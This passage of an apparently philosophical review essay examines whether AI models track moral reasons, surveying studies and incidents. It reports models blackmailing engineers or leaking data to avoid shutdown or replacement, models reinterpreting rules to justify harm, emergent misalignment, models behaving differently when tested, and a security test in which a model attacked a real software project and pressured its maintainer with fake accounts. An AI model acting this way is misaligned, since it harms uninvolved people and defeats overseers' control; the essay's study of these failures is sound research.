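Henselmans and colleagues challenge models with objections tailored to their arguments. They draw on the philosopher Douglas Walton, who catalogued common patterns of argument and the critical questions to ask about each. A model gives a verdict on a dilemma and explains its reasoning. A judge model then identifies the pattern of argument and asks the matching questions. For example, if the first model argued that releasing a file would have bad consequences, the judge might ask how likely they are and whether refusing would have worse ones. Two judge models then score the answers on whether the claims are believable, are relevant to the conclusion and together give enough reason to accept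 it.

Henselmans and colleagues expect an imitation to fail when someone challenges particular steps of its argument. That seems right for a model that has memorised a verdict and a sentence to justify it, but failure seems less likely for a model that can argue any side well. A good barrister can answer every question about a client's case without believing it, so her answers show how well she argues but not what motivates her.

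### Whether steady conduct is enough

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that tests of behaviour could, in principle, reveal what moves an AI system. They start from Rawls, who held that citizens of a just society act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Rawls wanted this distinction to exclude people who comply only while it suits them and would defect if the balance of power moved in their favour. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that, for Rawls's purposes, the problem with such people is that their compliance is fragile. On this reading, people act from a principle if they keep to it across changed circumstances, including those in which breaking it would benefit them, and this could in principle be observed without looking into their minds.

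One suggested test is to put an AI system in the majority in some votes and in the minority in others, and check that it respects the same principles in both. Such experiments are far easier with models than with people, because a researcher can give thousands of copies of a model the same case with one fact changed, and no copy needs to know what the others did. A senator asked to repeat a vote from the losing side would remember having won it.

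This would satisfy Wolf only if the agent responds to the reasons behind its principles. The promise-keeping daughter doesn't, because she keeps to her principle in every circumstance, even when she ought not to return the gun. A test for Wolf's condition therefore has to include cases where a good agent would make an exception. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar come closer to this condition when they describe Rawls's moral power more broadly, as the ability to judge and act in light of a wide range of moral norms.

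A difference remains even if an agent makes all the right exceptions. Suppose the man who gives generously to please his mother has a very wise mother, who wants him to give exactly when giving is right. His gifts then follow the reasons for generosity whenever her judgment does, but on Wolf's view he still does not deserve the credit a generous man does. A tester could tell him from a generous man by finding a case where his mother is mistaken, or by persuading him that she has changed her mind. If she were never mistaken and nobody could mislead him about her wishes, the two men's gifts might never differ.

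A model that has learned to work out what conscientious raters would approve of is in the son's position. Testers can look for requests where the model has every reason to expect approval for the wrong answer. If it gives the right answer anyway, approval-seeking becomes a worse explanation of its conduct. Steady conduct across changed circumstances can therefore be strong evidence of the ability Wolf describes, and the evidence gets stronger as testers rule out other explanations, but the conduct is not the same as the ability.

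Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also allow that separate software could provide the steadiness by intercepting forbidden actions. Suppose the clinic's assistant would release any file to anyone, but a filter blocks every release without consent. The filter keeps the records safe, but the assistant itself still doesn't respect privacy. They could reply that the agent is the whole system, including the filter. That would be a fair reply about refusals if the filter really tracked consent. But a filter that only blocks actions can't detect that the doctor with the unconscious patient should be told about the allergy, so the system would still lack part of the ability to do the right thing.

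Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's other defence is that people could not pass a stricter test either. Kant thought it "absolutely impossible by means of experience" to be completely certain that anyone, including ourselves, had ever acted purely from duty. They infer that we cannot fairly demand a proof from AI systems that we could not provide ourselves.

Kant's point is a good reason not to demand certainty, but it doesn't put people and models on the same footing. We have grounds for thinking that other people reason about right and wrong roughly as we do, since they have similar brains and learned morality in similar ways. Imitation of the published commentary on every well-known moral problem is also a serious rival explanation for what a language model says, but not for what a person says, since no person has memorised it all. Kant was also writing about the motive behind a particular act,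 whereas Wolf and Benson require an ability, which many acts together can reveal even when no single one could. We learn little about a shopkeeper from seeing him give correct change on one afternoon, but a good deal more from seeing him do it for years, including to small children who could not have counted it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note, but set aside, the possibility that a sophisticated system might recognise a test and behave differently in ordinary use. Such a system would be a clear case of the fragile compliance that worried Rawls, because it would keep to the principle only while someone was checking. Testers can change the patient, the doctor, the form and the consequences of refusing, but if the model can tell that a request comes from a tester, they also need to see how it handles requests from real patients and doctors.

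## Experiments that train models on reasons or on examples

A developer who wants the clinic's assistant to track consent could train it on explanations of why consent matters as well as on correct answers. AI companies have begun to try this. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In the accompanying post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it says it is exploring training methods to teach them why its principles matter.

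A model could learn to repeat explanations without learning anything about right and wrong. To find out what a model has learned, researchers train copies of it on different material and compare how the copies behave in situations unlike those in training. If the copy trained on explanations behaves better, it may have gained a tracking capacity. But it may instead have picked up a broad habit, such as refusing anything that looks risky, or learned a persona, a character that it imitates, such as a kind robot from a children's story.

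Further tests can help distinguish between a habit, a persona and a capacity to track reasons. A habit should persist when the reasons for it disappear. A persona should change when the text suggests that a different character is speaking, even if the reasons stay the same. An agent that can track reasons should respond when the reasons change and ignore the change of character.

### Good conduct with and without explanations

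In 2025 researchers tested AI models in fictional companies and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the AI company Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its models. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

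They first trained the model on about 10,000 responses to similar scenarios, in which the assistant always resisted temptation. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully and act openly, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant resisted temptation in these responses too, but more often discussed its ethical reasons. In one, it notes that altering some performance data would be falsification, agrees that the data make for an unfair comparison, and decides to object through the proper channels. Training on these new responses cut the misconduct rate to about 3%.

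A different set of examples, in which users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant advises them, worked at least as well. About 3 million tokens of this advice cut the rate to about 1%, while the temptation scenarios took about 85 million tokens to do the same. The assistant could only talk about someone else's dilemma in training, but in the tests it had tools and something to lose. A narrow rule about company email could not have carried over from these conversations to the tests, so the model must have learned something more general. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on temptation scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

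But these comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasons. The most effective instructions also told the assistant to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so the examples may have differed in the assistant's actions as well as its explanations. The advice has a similar problem. In the last step of its preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 19%. The rewriting clearly mattered, but it could have improved the advice, the reasons or both. A better experiment would keep the advice fixed and vary only the reasons given for it.

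A habit of deference could also explain the low rates, because a model that left every important decision to its managers would do well in all these scenarios. A merely deferential assistant would leave a patient's penicillin allergy out of her record if a hospital manager told it to, but one that understood why honesty matters would not.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes how training can produce such habits by accident. The researchers wanted their model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on examples of an assistant doing that. The model began to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask even when there was no need.

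There is more direct evidence of a persona. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in it was named Claude than when it had another name, although the name has no bearing on whether the sabotage is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and predicted how an AI in such a story would behave. They therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail.

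Repeating the name test after the advice training would help show whether the model had learned reasons that apply to any AI or only how Claude behaves. A model that starts by imitating a persona may still come to understand the reasons for what it does, just as a girl who copies her honest aunt may come to see why honesty matters. But until the girl understands this, she cannot tell when her aunt is wrong.

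### One set of examples, two reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, kept the examples the same and changed only the reasons. They used midtraining, a stage of training on specially written documents that comes between pretraining and the training on examples. They midtrained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained a fondness for certain cheeses by the value of affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained it by a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

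In questions about art, transport and fashion, the first copy consistently preferred the more affordable items. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural issues. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations.

Each copy learned more than a habit of choosing cream cheese, since it applied a value to things that the conversations never mentioned. But affordability isn't inherently the right reason to like cream cheese. The researchers chose that reason, and the copy trained on the other reason learned it too. As with training on labels, the method doesn't require the reasons to be good, and a model with the ability Wolf describes would have to be able to tell good reasons from bad. Researchers could test for that by justifying the same rule well to one copy and badly to another, and checking whether the bad justification has less effect.

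Li and colleagues also tested the method on more serious misconduct. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Midtraining followed by examples of good conduct cut the misconduct rate of Qwen3-32B from 54% to 7%. Training on examples that included written reasoning, without midtraining, cut it to 14%. For an earlier model, Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 68% to 5% with midtraining and to 48% without it. With enough examples, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero with or without midtraining, so for that model midtraining mainly reduced the number of examples needed.

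One experiment compared three versions of the same five rules. The first stated the rules alone, the second added the reasons for them, and the third added detailed subrules of about the same total length as the reasons. Both additions reduced misconduct, so explaining a rule is not the only way to help a model apply it to new situations.

The reasons did have one advantage. Models sometimes reinterpreted their own rules to justify a harmful act, much as an employee might decide that a ban on gifts does not cover free holidays. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules added and 2% with the reasons added. Because the two additions were equally long, the difference is unlikely to come from the amount of text. The model may have learned what the rules were for, but a general reluctance to look for loopholes would produce the same figures. Testers could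 distinguish these explanations by including cases where a rule's purpose calls for an exception, which a model would make if it understood the purpose but not if it were merely wary of loopholes.

### When examples contradict the reasons

The clinic's assistant would learn its raters' prejudice because releasing records to spouses earned it extra points. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar effect in models that had already learned a principle. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Under a charter, each voyage goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest voyages that year, whatever that crew charges. A clerk that cared only about profit would pick the cheapest crew.

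The researchers midtrained a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the two choices differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model trained this way followed the charter only 13% of the time.

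The drop is less surprising given the examples in the second set. Always choosing the cheapest crew matches all 8,192 of them, while following the charter matches 8,028, so training on them pushes the model towards profit. The model's new behaviour was also not clearly a mistake, since a human clerk who saw colleagues ignore the charter 164 times might conclude that the firm had abandoned it.

But in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before. In the terms of Benson's dissertation, its judgments no longer controlled its conduct. It also followed the charter less often when the charter's choice cost more, which is the sort of fragile compliance that worried Rawls. Price had made little difference to the model trained without the conflicting examples.

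In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a model would follow rules it knew only from documents. They trained it on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested it on the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained on the same examples but not on the documents about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them.

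This is weak evidence about the ability to track reasons, because the charter is full of arbitrary details. For example, if crews are otherwise tied, the voyage goes to the one with the lower registry number, which a clerk could not work out from an understanding of fairness. A better test would use cases that the charter does not cover but its purpose does. For instance, a crew might have had few voyages that year because it turned down all the unpleasant ones. A clerk who understood why the charter favours crews with little work might doubt that this crew deserved priority.

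Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compared reasons for following rules under even stronger pressure. They taught three copies of a model, gpt-oss-20b, the same five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. One copy was given no reason for the rules, one learned to follow them because its constitution said so, and one learned to follow them because they served American interests. When asked to explain their choices, the last two copies each gave the reason they had learned. The researchers then rewarded all three for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end, the three copies were about equally willing to answer these requests and did about equally well in tests for dishonesty and other misconduct.

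Each copy went through the original training only once, so the experiment could have missed a small difference between them. The reasons were also poor. The third copy learned that it should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which does little to explain why helping a poisoner is wrong. The result suggests that it makes little difference whether a model has *some* reason for its rules once training rewards breaking them, but a good reason might still make a difference.

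Later training can also weaken the effect of documents even when it doesn't reward bad conduct. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers midtrained one copy of a model on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same amount about AIs that behave badly. Both sets of documents explained the AIs' reasons for their choices. Both copies were then trained further on mathematics, coding and reasoning. They still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but showed no consistent difference in ordinary conversations or when working as agents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better.

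That last result would be hard to explain if models only imitated the AIs in their training documents. OpenAI suggests that documents about misconduct might make it easier for a model to learn good conduct later. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their documents were mostly about Claude's own character, and their later training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's later training included no safety training. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

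### Rewarding moral reasoning

In the experiments so far, models mostly learned reasons from documents or sample responses. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) instead rewarded a model for its reasoning as well as its decisions. They took dilemmas that people had disagreed about and asked Claude Sonnet 4 what each of three moral theories recommended. In one dilemma, the choice is whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who cannot fight now but soon will be able to again. According to Claude, a utilitarian, who wants the best outcome, would kill him. A deontologist, who is concerned with duties, would spare him, and so would a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do.

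An and Du trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on each theory. They trained the copies on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed and tested them on 50 others. A copy earned 3 points for choosing the act its theory recommended and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points, up to a total of 2, for each word it used from a list associated with the theory.

The score for a theory f was

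exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ)

where s_f is roughly the share of dilemmas in which the model chose what f recommended, the sum runs over all three theories, and τ controls how much the formula magnifies the gaps between them. The utilitarian copy's score for its theory rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological copy's from 0.207 to 0.657. Training in virtue ethics produced no improvement on the original 0.586.

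The model could have scored 0.964 without giving the utilitarian answer in 96% of the dilemmas. If τ were 0.1, for example, it would get about that score if its share of utilitarian choices were 40 percentage points higher than its share for each of the other theories. An and Du also report each copy's best score at any point in training, and the deontological copy's score later fell.

Still, the utilitarian copy clearly learned something it could apply to new dilemmas. It may have learned to weigh outcomes, or to pick whichever option breaks a rule. Testers could find out which by changing the dilemma so that the soldier's wounds will keep him from ever fighting again. Killing him would then no longer save anyone, so a model that weighs outcomes should spare him.

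The reward for reasoning only counts words, so it can't show whether a model reasons well. If "consequences" were on the utilitarian list, a model would get the same reward for writing "the consequences do not matter" as for weighing them carefully. An and Du also did not train a copy on decisions alone, so it is unclear whether the reward for reasoning helped. And because the same method can train a model in theories that contradict each other, success shows at most that the model can apply a theory, not that it could recognise a better one.

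### The same insecure code for a different purpose

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant answered ordinary programming requests with code that contained security flaws and never mentioned them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread of bad conduct emergent misalignment.

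*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. Neither control produced broad misconduct.

The second control is evidence that training can do more than fix a model's outputs. The code in the two models' training examples was identical and only its stated purpose differed, yet only one model began to praise Nazis. If the models had learned only what code to write, neither should have done so. The stated purpose must have affected what the training changed inside the model.

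Training makes the model more likely to respond to a request with the example code. When a teacher asks for flawed code, a helpful assistant is already fairly likely to provide it, so training doesn't need to change the model's general character much. But a helpful assistant is unlikely to hide a flaw in code when a user asks for ordinary code, and training can make this more likely by making the assistant more malicious in general. Betley and colleagues proposed a similar explanation, that the teaching purpose accounts for the insecure code without any bad intentions.

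This suggests a persona, as do other findings. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original. The teaching purpose seems to have protected the models' general character but done little to limit their habit of writing flawed code. A programmer who tracked the reasons would put flaws in a class exercise and keep them out of a bank's login page.

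Even the general character depended on the wording of the questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the teaching version and asked them questions unrelated to code. The copies almost never gave misaligned answers to the questions in their usual form, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the same questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. In one example, the assistant answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. Preparing a class does not make that a better answer, so the models were responding to a familiar cue rather than to a reason. Copies trained on secure code almost never gave such answers, with or without the note.

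In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set in which 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip.

The results of the teaching control also vary between experiments. GPT-4o, unlike GPT-4.1, gave almost no misaligned answers even with the note about a class. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the teaching version offered no visible protection. Across five measurements of three models trained on the teaching requests, 4.5% to 8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.75% to 5.25% across six measurements of three models trained on the original requests. These figures are too uncertain to show that the teaching version was worse, but they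 suggest that its benefit depends on the details of the training.

To find out whether a model responds to the purpose of a request, testers would have to separate that purpose from the words that usually signal it. For example, one user might need flawed code to test a security scanner, without mentioning teaching. Another might mention a class but want code for the school's real payroll system. A model that responded to the purpose would include flaws only for the first user, while one that had learned to respond to mentions of a class would include them only for the second.

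## What tests of finished models have found

Wolf's and Benson's conditions both require an agent to recognise what it ought to do and to act on that. A model may do the first well and the second badly, but most tests of finished models cover only the first, by asking for a verdict on a written case or for the reasons behind it. A few give the model tools and a task and record what it does.

Developers replace their best models every few months, so most of the models in these studies are out of date. Each result holds for the models tested, and newer ones may do better or worse.

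### High-minded reasons

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted moral reasoning into six stages by the reasons people give. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz cannot afford the drug that might save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. A child at Stage 1 might say Heinz shouldn't, because he would go to prison. Someone at Stage 4 might say people have to obey the law. At Stages 5 and 6, people appeal to abstract principles, such as a right to life that matters more than property.

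In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat and colleagues gave Heinz's dilemma and five others to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and the small Ministral 8B. Other models sorted more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's stages. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the answers and Stage 4 for 10%. The researchers put the usual human figures at about 20% for Stages 5 and 6 and about 50% for Stage 4. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

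The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training has taught the models to talk like people with mature moral judgment, without the development that normally leads to it. They argue that if models really reasoned about morality, larger models would have moved up through the stages and ended up near Stage 4, like most adults.

Neither Wolf nor Benson requires this. Wolf thinks responsible people may only need to be a certain way, however they got there, so a girl who argued from principles at age six would be no less responsible for having skipped Stage 4. The average adult is also an odd standard, because JoJo would benefit from a country full of people who think they must always obey the law.

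The researchers also acknowledge that their argument may be circular. Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the answers that raters reward, so models may score highly just because the training and the scoring favour the same language. As a partial check, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, which has had less training of this kind and uses fewer moral terms. But its average stage was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than GPT-4o's 5.22, so the check does little to support their explanation.

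Two of their findings could still count against a tracking capacity. One is that the scores hardly changed between dilemmas. A model could get similar scores without ignoring the facts, because a stage describes a type of reason, and very different reasons can belong to the same type. For example, a model might answer that a doctor should tell a patient the truth because she has a right to decide about her own treatment, and that people in an overloaded lifeboat should draw lots because their lives count equally. Both answers appeal to principles, and each responds to the facts of its case. To find out whether a model ignores the facts, a tester would have to change one of them, for instance by making Heinz's drug useless against his wife's disease.

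Some models' choices also did not seem to match their justifications. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps, often giving a Stage 5 or 6 justification for a choice that the researchers associated with Stage 3 or 4. This matters because an agent with a tracking capacity acts on the reasons it recognises. But Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons rather than choices, and people can defend either choice at any stage. Heinz might leave the drug alone because he is afraid of prison, or because another patient has an equal claim to it. A Stage 5 or 6 justification for leaving it is a mismatch only if it supports stealing the drug, as when a model argues that life matters more than property and then tells Heinz to respect the pharmacist's property.

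In most of the models, reasons and choices broadly agreed. The gaps were smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen model, both trained to reason at length. The study is therefore better evidence about how models talk than about whether they can track reasons.

### Finding what matters in a case

When a test scenario says "The patient has withdrawn her consent", the tester has already picked out the fact that matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues tested whether models could find such facts themselves. They compared GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 with members of the public. For each scenario, the models and the people listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a judgment, and named any further information they would want. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people compared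 the answers in pairs and picked the better one for each task.

The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published papers. Four of the six models did better than the public at finding the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse at any of the five tasks. The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the public at finding the relevant features, and the other three did about as well. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. None of the models differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

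The researchers' statistical model gives each contestant a strength β, with the public's strength set at 0. A contestant's chance of beating the public's answer is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's strength at finding relevant features was 0.14 on the published scenarios and −0.35 on the new ones. This means its chance of winning a comparison fell from about 53% to about 41%.

The public also had an advantage, because several people answered each scenario and the researchers entered only the best answer in the comparisons. A model could lose to that answer and still do better than most people. In the second experiment, the researchers also included professional philosophers, whose answers did no better than the public's. Philosophers may be no better than other people at noticing what matters, or they may be better at it in ways the untrained judges could not recognize. If the judges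 missed this, the ratings partly measure how convincing an answer sounds.

The cause of the drop is also unclear, because the new scenarios differed from the old ones in several ways. The models may have done well on the published scenarios because they had seen them in training, or badly on the new ones because of the irrelevant details. Adding irrelevant details to only some of the new scenarios would separate these explanations. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on the new scenarios, since the researchers used it to rewrite them before testing it.

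Zhu and Lazar (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, which re-examined MoReBench, a test for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Even strong models had covered only about 60% to 75% of the points. They thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had listed points while the models wrote essays, and a good essay leaves things out. So they asked the models to write checklists too. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89% of the philosophers' points, GPT-5.4's covered 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered about 84%.

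Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific. MoReBench's instructions called for points that most good answers would include, and GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the points as breaking that rule. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote these, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

These results are good evidence that models know more about what matters morally than their essays revealed, but weaker evidence of discernment. Checklists by Mistral 7B v0.1, a small model from 2023, covered about 86% of the philosophers' points, nearly as many as GPT-5.4's. A model that lists every moral consideration it knows will probably include most of those points. The rewritten test has a similar weakness, since the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 on it and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either small models reason about these cases almost as well as large ones, or the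 test has become too easy to distinguish them.

The study also doesn't overturn the results of Kilov and colleagues, who included Lazar. MoReBench's dilemmas are neatly written and make the important facts obvious, and Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on them and still fail in messier settings. A model may be able to list what matters in a situation but fail to notice it when it isn't pointed out. But Claude Opus 4.6 is much newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it might notice more of what matters in the new scenarios too.

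### Contradictions and rewordings

Keshet complains that models defend a principle in one conversation and abandon it in another, and researchers have tried to measure this kind of inconsistency. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). In one of their four scenarios, a dying woman with dementia wakes up frightened every morning and asks where her husband is. He died five years ago, but her child tells her he is at the grocery store.

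For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts that focused on duties, three on outcomes and three on character. They translated the answers into logical formulas and looked for conflicts between the answers in each set of three. The highest rate of contradiction they report is 78%, for the duty prompts in the dementia scenario, where 7 of the 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across the whole study, 19 of the 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%, and two thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and type of prompt had no conflicts.

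Even these figures are hard to interpret, because the prompts differed in more than their wording. In one prompt about the dying woman, the objection is that lying to her violates a universal duty. In another, it is that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule ahead of the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both objections are followed by the question "Is this morally correct?", where "this" means lying in the first prompt and telling the truth in the second.

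Llama leaned towards telling the lie in its first answer and was undecided in its second. Nokhiz and colleagues count the two answers as conflicting because the right choice depends on motives and consequences in the first, and on weighing honesty against harm in the second. Most people would probably think the two answers make nearly the same point. The method can also miss real failures, because a model that answers "it depends" to everything will never contradict itself.

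Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested simpler inferences. One is that if you must do something, you may do it. Another is that if you may not do something, it is not true that you must. These two inferences are logically equivalent, but even the best models tested were often inconsistent about them. Some of this inconsistency may be due to ordinary English. In one example, a model should infer "You can choose to take care of your health" from "You must take care of your health". A careful reader might refuse, because "can choose" suggests that you could also choose not to.

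The strongest evidence on consistency comes from Libert and colleagues, whose scenarios include the AI agent that detects a chemical leak. In their other scenarios, an agent may recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer, or may answer a question about how a financial company uses customers' data instead of sending a link to the policy, as instructed. The researchers tested nine models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1.

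Rewording a scenario without changing any relevant fact sometimes greatly changed how often a model took a particular action. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest difference between two wordings was 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one case.

But the models also responded to changes that mattered. Claude recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer 96% of the time when it cost very little and 2% of the time when it cost half her monthly pension. As the leak became more dangerous, every model intervened more often unless it was already intervening almost every time. Clear reversals were rare, although GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, then more often again at the highest price.

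The models are a bit like a bathroom scale that gives higher readings for heavier people but changes by ten kilos when someone moves it to another room, so nobody should rely on a single reading. Libert and colleagues think their data fit two explanations. The wording may partly obscure a coherent way of deciding, or the models may have none and the wording may always help determine the decision. On either explanation, price and danger clearly influence the models, which is part of what a tracking capacity requires, but that influence is too easy to disrupt for the models to have the full capacity.

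Wolf's pluralism affects how much the other results matter. Libert and colleagues mark a model down if it chooses each option about half the time, as most of the models did when customers asked about their data. But they designed the basic scenarios so that both options were defensible, and an agent that picks one today and the other tomorrow has not made a moral mistake. A man who spends some free Saturdays with his sister and others helping at a food bank may fully appreciate the reasons for both.

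The versions in which everyone involved prefers the same option are more informative. Libert and colleagues score these as 2c − 1, where c is the proportion of trials in which the model chose that option. Claude's score of 0.43 on the questions about data means that it chose correctly about 72% of the time. In some of its failures, it insisted on disclosing details from the company's internal documents after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. Like the daughter who returned her neighbour's gun, Claude seems to have acted on a good value, in this case openness, without recognising that the reasons for it no longer applied.

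GPT-5.4 chose correctly every time in those versions but came last overall, because the overall score also depends on how steady a model is when both options are defensible, and in those cases it was erratic. Llama 3.3, a much older model, got a perfect score for the chemical leak. But it apparently did what the engineer on site asked at every level of danger, so its score is not evidence that the danger affected its choices. The separate results are therefore more useful than the ranking for studying Wolf's condition.

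In another experiment, the same researchers used an existing scenario in which an AI agent has a chance to trade illegally on inside information, and varied how randomly the model picked its words. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade 5.3% of the time with no randomness and 53.3% of the time at a moderate setting. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every setting. More randomness in word choice does not make insider trading more acceptable, so DeepSeek's refusals cannot have rested on a very firm grasp of what was wrong with it. The other two models' refusals could come from such a grasp or from a fixed rule against anything that looks like insider trading.

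### An attack during a security test

All of these studies gave the model a written dilemma to resolve. A test in July 2026 showed how a model acted when nobody had asked it a moral question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how good Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was at hacking. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic normally uses with its publicly released models were off.

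According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute discovered the problem when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, also describes unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

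With the safeguards off, the incident is weaker evidence about the products Anthropic's customers use but better evidence about the model itself. If the safeguards resemble the filter on the clinic's assistant, they can stop a harmful action without improving the model's ability to recognize why it is harmful.

The incident also tested whether the model would find out for itself that the maintainer was a stranger with no connection to the exercise. This mattered because the institute had asked for an attack on the simulated network, but the same sort of attack on the maintainer's project was a serious wrong.

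Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later reran the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it believed this, its mistake may have been about the facts rather than about right and wrong, like that of an actor who fires a real gun thinking it is a prop.

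Two findings make it less convincing to excuse Mythos 5's attacks on the grounds that it thought its targets were simulated. The justifications it gave for thinking so were invalid, and it frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

However, the replays really were simulations, so a model that concluded its targets were not real was correct, even if its reasons were bad. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it did not always believe this, unless it took those questions to be about what was true within the story.

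### Knowing better and doing better

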